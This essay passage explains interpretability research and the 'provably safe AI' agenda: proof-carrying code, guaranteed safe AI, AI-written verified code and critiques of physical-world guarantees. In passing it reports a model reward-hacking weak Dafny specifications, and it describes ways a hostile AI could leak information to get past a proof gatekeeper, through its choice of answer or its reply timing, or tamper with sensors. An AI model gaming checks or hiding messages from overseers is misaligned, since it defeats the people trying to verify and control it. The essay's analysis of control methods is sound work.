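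MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date, solved 30. Only MIPS solved 13 of the tasks, and only GPT-4 Turbo solved 11. The totals don't show that MIPS is the better programmer, because GPT-4 Turbo had to guess each rule from a pair of ten-item lists, with three attempts, and Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly. They point out that the comparison can show only whether the two methods complement each other.

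The method failed when a network's memory was noisy or held continuous quantities instead of whole numbers. It would also be hard to scale up. Two bits can be matched to clusters in 24 ways, three in 40,320 and four in about 21 trillion. The largest memory needed for any of the 62 tasks held 81 numbers, whereas the largest Llama-2 model uses 8,192 at each layer for every word or word fragment it reads.

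### Do sparse autoencoders find real features?

Large language models pose a further problem, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The most popular remedy is the *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a network's activity into separate features. It treats the activity at any moment, **x**, as a sum of features **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on from a very large dictionary:

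**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + *z*₃**d**₃ + …

Nearly all the *z*'s are zero. Training rewards the tool for rebuilding **x** accurately from as few features as possible, in the hope that each feature will represent something people recognize, such as legal language or a DNA sequence. Such features would be natural building blocks for a readable program. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested using the tool to extract a model's map in the model's own coordinates.

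Tegmark then helped to test sparse autoencoders in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used them to classify text from a model's internal activity, for example to tell whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. They used 113 datasets and made the task harder in four ways: few examples, lopsided categories, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. If the autoencoders' features matched real concepts, they should have helped most in these conditions. But adding autoencoders to a toolkit of five standard methods brought no consistent improvement, and in direct comparisons they did no better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The researchers accept that autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks.

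Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether four leading autoencoder designs could recover 3,200 known features from artificial data. In the more realistic of two set-ups, three designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth found 43 per cent, although all four reconstructed the data fairly well. On real language models, they compared normal autoencoders with versions whose key parts were fixed at random values or kept close to random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones, and were just as good for editing what a model knows. A good score on the usual tests is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

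These results make Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 optimism look premature. They wrote that interpretability had made more fundamental progress in one year than all of traditional neuroscience had.

### Extracting programs from transformers

Michaud and colleagues hoped to extend MIPS to transformers, the kind of network used in nearly all large language models. Other groups have since extracted programs from transformers by different methods.

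In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained small transformers, each on a single task, such as sorting numbers or finding the most frequent letter in a string. They translated each one into a dialect of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They then removed everything that hardly affected the output, requiring the shortened program to give the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. One translation shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three, which in effect count the letters and choose the most common.

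The method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks where a network could handle inputs longer than those it had trained on, and on none of the three where no network could. On a second set of tasks, which involved recognising patterns in strings of symbols, it worked for nine of the 14 networks that handled longer inputs and none of the three that did not. Huang and colleagues conclude that networks which generalise often contain a simple program and that the others probably do not. This is a problem for safety, because people most need to understand the networks that behave unpredictably in new situations.

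Another approach is to design networks that are easy to read from the start. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from one such design, its "Discrete Transformer". This approach does not help anyone understand the ordinary models that companies have already trained.

The largest attempt to turn ordinary models into readable programs is *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, by Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026). They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 examples of the behaviour of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each word draws on the others. Claude wrote Python programs to imitate each head, at a total cost of about $150. They then replaced heads in working models with these programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent. Scores on question-answering tests held up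 until they had replaced 30 to 40 per cent.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. Many of the programs do little more than point to the first word of the text, and heads that do this seem to matter little. In TinyLlama, one of the models, deleting the best-matched heads, up to about a quarter of the total, did no more harm than replacing them with programs. The programs also imitate only which words a head attends to. The information the head passes on, and the rest of the model, still depend on unreadable weights. The quality of the imitation is also uncertain, since the paper gives the average match for GPT-2 as 69 per cent in one place and 61 per cent in another.

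In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), researchers replaced two of GPT-2's attention heads with small programs and retrained the model until it did a narrow task perfectly. In one version of the experiment, they could then remove both programs without changing the model's decisions, presumably because the rest of the network had learned to do the task without them. A model can therefore contain a readable program that has no effect on its behavior.

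### Is there a short program to find?

Tegmark's approach comes from physics, where a few compact laws, often found through symmetry, explain a wide range of observations. But there may be no short program for language tasks such as writing a letter of condolence or judging whether a joke is funny. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple program, because its training data are so varied. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily.

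Both groups still think parts of a model may be simple. Tegmark and Omohundro write that language models "aren't irreducible blobs", because the same small circuits recur in them and some models split into modules. One example from Huang and colleagues is the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. They extracted a program that does this from a small transformer, and other researchers have found the same mechanism in real language models.

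Much of what a model learns will never fit into a short formula. For example, no law of nature gives the coordinates of 40,000 places. But a program could store such facts in a table, where people can check them, and look them up with short code. Skills that consist of many small exceptions are harder to convert, because the code for them might be as long and obscure as the original weights.

Tegmark and Omohundro want computers to check the code, so it does not strictly have to be short. But the 16-million-line translation shows that once the code exists, a person or machine still has to find the structure in it.

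They hoped that AI would take over this work. One option is for an AI system to write out its own knowledge as code, but they feared that this might require AGI, by which time it could be too late. The other is for one AI system to reverse-engineer another. Hayes and colleagues provided an early example by using Claude on models with at most about three billion weights.

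## How the provably safe systems proposal is meant to work

Tegmark wants readable code so that people can prove it is safe. *Provably Safe Systems*, his 2023 paper with Omohundro, is a plan for controlling powerful AI through such proofs. The paper starts from the premise that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Even a superintelligence that could outwit every human supervisor could not find two even numbers with an odd sum or prove a false theorem. People could therefore use the work of an AI they don't trust, as long as the work came with a proof of safety.

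### A proof that covers every input

Formal verification means proving that a program or device meets its specification. The two-line program for adding binary numbers that Tegmark's group extracted from a neural network is short enough to serve as an example. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the output of addition must be a valid list of binary digits whose value equals the sum of the inputs' values. A proof covers every pair of numbers, whereas an engineer could test the program on a million pairs and still miss a mistake that affects only very long numbers.

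After *k* columns, let *A* and *B* be the values of the input digits read so far, *S* the value of the digits written so far, and *c* the carry. The proof shows that this equation always holds:

*S* + *c* × 2ᵏ = *A* + *B*

Before the first column everything is zero, so the equation is true. In each new column, the number of 1s among the two digits and the old carry equals the digit written plus twice the new carry. For example, with three 1s, the program writes 1 and carries 1, and 3 = 1 + 2. Both sides therefore grow by the same amount, and the equation stays true however many columns there are. If both numbers begin with a 0, nothing is left to carry at the end, and the output is the exact sum.

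A *proof checker* is a program that automatically checks each step of such an argument. Finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to check the finished one. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for mainstream mathematics that is just 300 lines of Python. People would need to understand the checker and the specification, but not the program or its proof.

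They expect AI to shorten the search for a proof by breaking it into parts. If a proof of 40 binary digits splits into two independent halves, searching for each half separately means trying about two million candidates (2²⁰ + 2²⁰) instead of about a trillion (2⁴⁰).

### A chip that runs only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro define five terms, which the table applies to a computer chip that runs only programs with a valid proof.

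| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | Any hardware, software, social arrangement or mixture of these that provably meets a formal specification | The chip, its programs and the rules for changing them |
| Provably compliant hardware | A physical device that provably meets a formal specification | The chip |
| Proof-carrying code | Software that can supply a proof that it meets a formal specification | A program for the chip |
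| Provable contract | Secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it allows an action | The part of the chip that checks proofs |
| Provable meta-contract | Secure hardware that controls how people create or change provable contracts | The part that accepts a new rule only after a proper vote |

Suppose the specification is that no program may contact a computer outside an approved list.

1. An AI writes a program and a proof that the program will never do so.
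2. The chip checks the proof. If any step fails, the program does not run.
3. If the proof is valid, the program runs, and the chip stores the result so that it need not check the same program again.
4. Anyone who wants to change the specification must follow the meta-contract, for example by winning a vote.
5. If someone tries to open the chip, sensors detect it and the chip erases its cryptographic keys.

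The check depends only on the proof, so it works the same way whether a careful engineer or a hostile AI wrote the program. The computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in the 1990s, and its early uses included ruling out some basic programming errors. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to anything an AI might do with a dangerous machine.

A developer could avoid one such chip by buying a different one, so the plan needs a global standard that binds every maker of powerful hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them. In their example, terrorists who wanted to design and spread a virus would need a proof of safety at every stage, from the design software to the DNA synthesiser to the drones. Such chips could also enforce limits like the expiring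 licences and location checks in Aguirre's later plan.

### What the neural networks would do

The plan divides the making of proof-carrying code into four tasks:

- discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge;
- writing the specification;
- writing code that meets it;
- proving that the code meets it.

People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and AI would do most of the remaining work. But Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished product will generally not be a neural network, because neural networks are so hard to verify. An unverified network could still recommend actions if it also supplied a proof that each one was safe.

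In the short talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compared the proposal to the way people use human experts. If Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the method as code and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

Tegmark also conjectured that smarter systems can write down a larger share of what they know. Cats can't code, and people can put a modest fraction of their knowledge into programs. If he is right, his plan will get easier as AI gets more dangerous. However, people are much smarter than cats and still can't write down how they recognise a friend's face, so a system may be unable to write down some of its knowledge until long after it has become dangerous.

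### Is it the only path?

In their paper's subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". They base this claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, not his better-known incompleteness theorem. By the completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that, since computers have a finite number of states, if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to make the system unsafe, and a hostile superintelligence may well find it.

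This is sound in principle, since one could prove any true claim about a finite machine by checking every state it can reach. But the proof might be impossibly long, since even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. When engineers fail to find a proof, they can't tell whether the system has a flaw or is safe for reasons too complicated to write down. If it has a flaw, the flaw may be just as hard to find as a proof.

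Tegmark and Omohundro are more persuasive about the limits of other methods. Testing can reveal a problem but can't show that none remains. Training a model on human preferences makes bad behaviour rarer, but a determined user can often still bring it out. These are good reasons to think that only a proof can give a guarantee, but they don't show that an AI without a proof is uncontrollable. In the body of the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro write more cautiously that their approach "may be the *only* guaranteed solution".

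### World model, specification and verifier

The specification for the adder is about nothing except its output. "Do not injure anyone" is about what the output causes, so proving it requires a mathematical description of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a framework that includes one. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio and Russell. A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

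- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's other parts, the road, the weather and nearby people. The specification would be a ranked set of rules about driving and avoiding collisions. While the car is moving, monitors would check that the world model's assumptions still hold. If they do not, a backup system with a simpler specification would take over.

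Because nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could include a range of possible behaviour, all of which the proof would have to cover. A wider range makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain. If the model allows pedestrians to do anything at all, it may be impossible to prove that any moving car is safe.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives the ends of each scale and one level in between.

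| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |
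| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: a program that automatically searches for inputs that cause failures | A guarantee with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, engineers can run tests for a limited time and calculate how much remains untested. At level 9, they have a mathematically sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero. The most ambitious world model from the 2023 paper, which would be based on the laws of physics, belongs at level 4 on the scale for world models.

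This framework is more flexible than the 2023 plan. The guarantee can be a probability, and the AI can remain a neural network if the verifier is able to show that its outputs are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of an unreliable world model. If a proof covers *n* steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the real system will meet its specification with a probability of at least

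(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.9 per cent over a thousand steps but only 37 per cent over a million steps. Like Ord's formula for the collider calculations, this separates the strength of an argument from the chance that its assumptions are false.

Proponents defend the extra effort by pointing to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory has since cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. By contrast, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple's employer, the British government research agency ARIA, has funded work on the framework. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* includes tools that let teams of AI agents produce verified results.

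### Can AI write the code and the proofs?

Formal verification has been rare mainly because it takes so much expert work. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis Tegmark supervised, that the proof is often three to ten times as long as the code and that large projects can take years. The 2023 plan depends on AI doing this work quickly and cheaply.

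In September 2025, Tegmark's group and the Beneficial AI Foundation, which he also works with, published the largest test of this ability so far. Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked AI models to write the code and the proof, a task they call *vericoding*. They contrast it with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and hopes the AI's version works. A model usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

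| Language | Tasks solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus/Rust | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

People usually quote the rates in the middle column, which are higher than any one model achieved. Dafny and Verus leave routine steps of a proof to an automatic solver. Verus proofs must also account for details of real Rust programs, such as numbers too large for their reserved space. Lean gives the author more control but requires writing out more of the proof. The tasks differed between languages, but *AlgoVeri* (2026) compared matching specifications in all three and also found Dafny the easiest for AI.

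Tegmark likes to cite progress on an easier task, in which a person supplies the code and the AI only has to complete the proof. The success rate in Dafny rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year, but the 68 per cent is for one model and the 96 per cent combines several. The best single model in 2025 scored 89 per cent, still a large improvement.

The Lean results were soon out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), another thesis from Tegmark's group, retested 423 of the Lean tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent under nearly the original conditions. Yao then let it reason before answering, remember its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of mathematics. With these changes it solved 60.3 per cent with up to ten model calls per task, and 95 per cent with up to 50. The original results had therefore greatly understated what AI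 could do with better tools and more time.

Most of those tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, tested AI agents on 43 larger projects, each made of several connected modules, with 2,705 specifications in all. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. There were ten projects that no agent completed. The hardest specifications required long chains of intermediate results, and the agents that succeeded built collections of these results and reused them across proofs. For safety, the number of completed projects matters more than the share of specifications proved, because a single unproved specification could leave a dangerous bug undetected.

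### A proof too long to read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which exists only as Lean code, is the best evidence yet that people can trust a proof no one has read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge produced it through months of expert-guided work with Claude, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the MIT mathematician Sutherland (2026), reports that one of the independent checkers accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

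The Riemann proof fits the 2023 premise very well. It was hard to find, easy to check, and convincing even though an AI did much of the work. It needed an expert's guidance, but Torres also notes that OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro had only hoped that AI would soon overtake people at proving theorems.

These successes are most directly relevant to the last of the four tasks, proving that code meets a specification. The vericoding tests also cover writing the code. The mathematical results are some evidence about discovering knowledge, but a computer can already check a theorem written in Lean, unlike most of what a language model has learned about people or biology. Extracting that knowledge as code remains an unsolved problem. The results also provide little evidence about the chip, which requires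 proofs about a physical device.

### Writing the specification

Mathematicians had an unusually good specification for the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that certain zeros of one function all lie on a single line. Lean's library already contained a formal version, which experts could compare with the original. But writing a formal specification can be difficult even in mathematics. Tan describes a project in which expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of one theorem into Lean.

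Software specifications can fail in much simpler ways. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, and a checker will accept a proof that it does, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Of the successful solutions that Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand, about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had poor translations from other languages.

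AI systems can learn to exploit such gaps. Tan trained a model by rewarding it whenever Dafny accepted its work, and its success rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. He then found that it often satisfied weak specifications without solving the intended problems. After he removed the flawed tasks and let the model revise its answers, its success rate rose from 9.7 to only 31.1 per cent.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the word "verified" can be. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another group's method for generating programs, and Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the results on one set of simple tasks. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what the output should be, and only 1.9 per cent had one that referred to a separately defined specification. For most of them, Dafny had confirmed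 basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop. The original method was not designed to prove more than that, so the mistake is to report acceptance as if it meant correctness. In the researchers' own system, which requires a link to a specification, 11 to 15 per cent of verified programs still failed hidden tests.

Tegmark and Omohundro answer that engineers need not wait for a formal definition of harm, because many valuable specifications are easy to write, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues give the further example of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such safeguards would not by themselves stop an AI from deceiving or manipulating people, but they would take away some of the tools it could use to do damage.

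The messaging app Signal is now a test of this approach. Tegmark said in November 2025 that his team was verifying it. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, described a joint project with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify both the app's protocol and the Rust code that implements it. Lean FRO also reported that AI had helped verify part of the programming language Move in 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without it. Signal's code may be harder to verify. Tan built a set of tasks from a cryptographic library that Signal uses, and his system's first results on them were weak.

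## Whether proofs can guarantee safety in the physical world

A proof that Signal's code meets its specification covers only the code, not the phone it runs on or a thief who watches the owner type the passcode. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs about machines that act on the world, such as drones and DNA synthesisers, but critics doubt that anyone can provide them.

### Proofs are about symbols

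Andrew Dickson published one of the fullest criticisms in 2024. He argues that a proof can guarantee only what happens in a mathematical description of the world, and that every such description is simplified. His main example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions to software.

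Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework for guaranteed safe AI, answered him and other critics (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). She accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but points out that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" is imprecise but may still be true. Researchers call a model *sound* if everything it implies is true, however much it leaves open. A sound model is enough to prove safety if even the worst case it allows is acceptable.

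This also answers another of Dickson's objections, that nobody can collect complete data about the starting state of a complicated system, because a model that works with ranges does not need exact measurements.

### A sound bound, and how it fails

Suppose an AI manages a cold store that must not get warmer than 12°C. To save power, it asks to switch the cooler off for ten minutes. The thermometer reads 4.5°C and is accurate to half a degree, so the room is somewhere between 4 and 5°C. The engineers' model assumes that leaking heat warms the room by between 0.2 and 0.5°C a minute. After *t* minutes the temperature is therefore at most

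5 + 0.5*t*.

After ten minutes the bound is 10°C, so the request is provably safe, although nobody knows the exact temperature or the exact leak. But this caution means the checker would refuse a request for 20 minutes, because the bound would be 15°C, even though the room might reach only 8°C.

Suppose the engineers forgot about the door, and somebody leaves it open, which adds 1°C a minute. After ten minutes the room will be between 16 and 20°C. Every step of the proof is still correct and a proof checker would still accept it, but the assumption about the leak is false. If someone leaves the door open one time in fifty, the guarantee holds 98 per cent of the time, not always as it seemed to.

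Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. The model predicts a thermometer reading of at most 7.0°C after three minutes. With the door open, the reading would be at least 7.1°C, so the monitor would detect the mismatch and switch the cooler back on while the room was still at or below 9.5°C. Short time limits help for the same reason. Ammann describes designs in which a simple backup controller takes over before the AI can put the system beyond recovery, so the verifier only has to check a few steps ahead.

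Monitoring works for a cold store because the room warms slowly and someone can cool it down again. It is much less useful against a virus, which nobody can recall after its release, or against an AI that can tamper with the sensors.

Omohundro defends physical guarantees by noting that engineers build bridges that last for generations by following well-tested rules, and that a proof checker could confirm that a new design follows them. One commenter answered that the rules work because designers want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a collapse could search for a bridge that obeys every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agrees that present engineering standards would not stop such an adversary. He wants proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of adversaries. These proofs would work only if the class were specified correctly, and a hostile superintelligence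 may know of attacks its opponents have never thought of.

### Is this DNA dangerous?

Dickson also thinks that the gravest threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022 researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the necessary data would be just as infeasible. Scientists at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain in the same detail would take more than a billion terabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular program-testing tool, is equally doubtful, and said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that requiring synthesisers to verify that their DNA is safe for humans amounts to asking for "a thousand years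 of progress in microbiology".

Ammann replies that a cautious test needs to model much less than a whole body. A virus has to get into a cell to infect someone. The test could pair each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model only a tiny patch of membrane around the two. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect people. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, just as the cold-store checker blocked a harmless request.

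She concedes that even this is too hard at present. It also misses some dangers, because DNA can do harm without encoding a virus that infects people. It could carry the gene for a toxin or encode a pathogen that attacks wheat.

Omohundro gives a more practical answer in a comment on Ammann's reply. He writes that a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and the synthesiser would make only those. He says he and Tegmark never wanted a machine to work out which DNA is safe. The proof would then have to cover little more than a comparison between two strings of letters. This is feasible, but it is a form of access control that leaves the difficult biological judgement to the board. The board could make a mistake, or approve two fragments that become dangerous when joined. Researchers would also have to wait for permission to make anything new.

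Dickson raises a further problem that applies to any physical device. A buyer may have a flawless proof about a synthesiser but no way of knowing whether it describes the machine they bought, which could have faulty parts or hidden back doors. He thinks relying on such proofs would require intensive and continuous inspection. Ammann suggests cryptographic certificates that tie a proof to a particular machine, but agrees that people would also need good reason to believe that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

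### People are harder to model than viruses

Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Nor does she think it suits problems that depend on what particular individuals do. This is a large concession, because Hawking and his co-authors had warned in 2014 that machines might manipulate political leaders, and proving that a conversation is harmless would require a sound model of the listener.

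Her alternative is to restrict what a dangerous AI can communicate. Suppose people ask it for the smallest prime number above a million, with a proof. Only 1,000,003 is correct, so the AI can give that answer or decline, and its choice conveys at most one bit of information. A request for a program that sorts a list is riskier, because many programs would work. If there are 1,024 acceptable answers, the AI can hide about ten bits in its choice, enough to pick one message out of a thousand. Ammann would therefore require a proof that the answer is unique, or at least limit how many answers are acceptable.

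Commenters pointed out that the AI might also send information through how long it takes to reply, so the proof would have to cover timing as well. One also asked how much economically valuable work consists of tasks where soundness and uniqueness can be proved. The share is probably small, because a company's request for a marketing plan or a diagnosis does not have one provable answer.

### Has the problem only moved?

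Hatfield-Dodds's most general objection is that Dalrymple and colleagues' framework moves the difficulty of making AI safe into the world model and the safety specification rather than removing it. Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He attended the workshop where the framework took shape and was offered co-authorship, but he does not believe its central claims.

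The objection is much older than the framework. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects earlier versions of it to support his view that nobody can fully control advanced AI. The computer scientist Donald Knuth warned users about bugs in some code with the words "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". Smith wrote that a program "proven correct" may still not do what its makers intend. Rodd argued that anything that can fail will fail, however good the design.

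Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, according to which no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has some non-trivial property, such as never deleting a file. Omohundro and Russell both give the standard reply that engineers do not have to verify every possible program. They can restrict themselves to programs designed to be easy to verify, as Tegmark's group did with its binary adder.

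Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts that the people who build AGI will bother. He guesses from conference attendance that 1 per cent of AI researchers work on safety. Even if each were ten times as productive as other researchers, they would have only about a 9 per cent chance of building AGI first (0.1 out of 1.09). Conference attendance is a poor way to predict who will build AGI, but he was right about what companies would do, since the leading systems are huge neural networks that no one designed for verification.

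Ammann's best reply to the charge that her method moves the problem is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world. In hers, they are written down, so outsiders can inspect and correct them. A company that relies on testing also assumes that its tests resemble real use, but may never say so. Someone reading the written model of the cold store could at least notice that it leaves out the door, though nobody can check a list for assumptions that no one has thought of.

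In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed systems when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but advanced AI in general when arguing that they are necessary. He also thought that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there were a real guarantee. The first complaint is fair. The second goes too far, because a monitor can catch false assumptions. But anyone who needs a monitor should describe the guarantee as conditional. He called the whole agenda vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was premature, since the framework paper was less than a year old and several projects had only just received funding.

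### What happened when Britain paid for it

Most of that funding came from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose *Safeguarded AI* home page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027, to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. He intended its success to persuade the world that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks a proof of safety before letting the AI's output through.

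The plan included giving £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, then cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the proposals were due. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He had already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. General-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the winner was supposed to develop, so ARIA put the money into tools those models could use.

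This bears on Dickson's last objection, that AI's help will come too late. He expected AI to get better at finding proofs, but thought that modelling the world and writing specifications would remain hard until superintelligence arrived. Ammann expected narrower AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find mistakes in it, while people checked the result. AI has since become much better at finding proofs, as both of them expected. There is much less evidence about its ability to model the world, and ARIA's revised plan still treats modelling as a research problem.

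ARIA (2026) announced on 30 April that Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Ammann after almost three years. The next month, Ammann gave a second reason for the change of direction in *Safeguarded AI*, a new statement of the programme's aims. Ammann wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. This is a bigger setback for Tegmark and Omohundro than the cancelled competition, because their plan depends on a global standard for powerful hardware.

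One open question in the same document is whether ARIA can assume that leading AI models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". Proof checking is supposed to let people use an AI they do not trust. But AI will also help write the models and specifications, and no checker can certify that those are right, so a deceptive assistant could still do harm through them.

### Retreat to cyberspace

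In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for work on cybersecurity. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that software is a better place to start because an attacker who can only send "bits through wires" has limited options. If a proof confines a program to its specified behaviour, the attacker has nothing to exploit. Dalrymple had earlier suggested, as a demonstration, a verified firewall for power grids and water systems that now send their signals over the internet.

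There is a good precedent in HACMS, an American military programme that built formally verified flight software between 2012 and 2017, including for a manned helicopter. Expert attackers could not break in. The obstacle was the labour required. The verified operating-system core seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, reports that a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, and proved that decompressing a file always gives back the original. She compares the work now needed to the work that prevented year-2000 computer failures.

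ARIA, the agency funding the work, acknowledges that the work does not cover phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical eavesdropping on hardware. By its estimate, purely technical attacks account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so perfect code would still leave well over half of that cost. It also warns that a specification may be incomplete, engineers may have missed a real route of attack, and the hardware and software they trust may fail. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds raise largely the same objections.

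Its answer is to have an independent group attack the verified software. Teams will spend six weeks building and verifying a component, and the group will then spend a week trying to break it. After another week of review, the teams will choose a harder target. If the attackers keep getting in through gaps in the specifications, the critics' doubts about proofs will have been right even for software.

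The first projects were due to start in September 2026, but ARIA had not announced the winners by early December. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theoretical projects as closed and others as continuing. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for describing uncertain systems. That may be valuable, but it is not the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for, and ARIA plans to take on physical systems only as its tools mature.

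### What is within reach

The guarantees under discussion differ enormously in difficulty.

| Guarantee | What people must still trust | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| A program meets its specification | The specification, the proof checker and the hardware | Engineers have done it for small systems, and AI is making it much cheaper |
| A synthesiser makes only DNA on an approved list | The list, and that nobody has altered the machine | Feasible, though secure hardware is a serious challenge |
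| A power grid stays within safe limits with a stated probability | That the model covers every important cause | Plausible for well-understood systems with monitors and backups |
| A new DNA sequence cannot harm anyone | A nearly complete model of biology | Out of reach |
| A chatbot will never manipulate its users | A sound model of human psychology | Out of reach, and Ammann does not propose it |

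The first two would be useful even without the others, because an AI that could not break into a water system or order a dangerous virus would have fewer ways to hurt people, whatever its goals.

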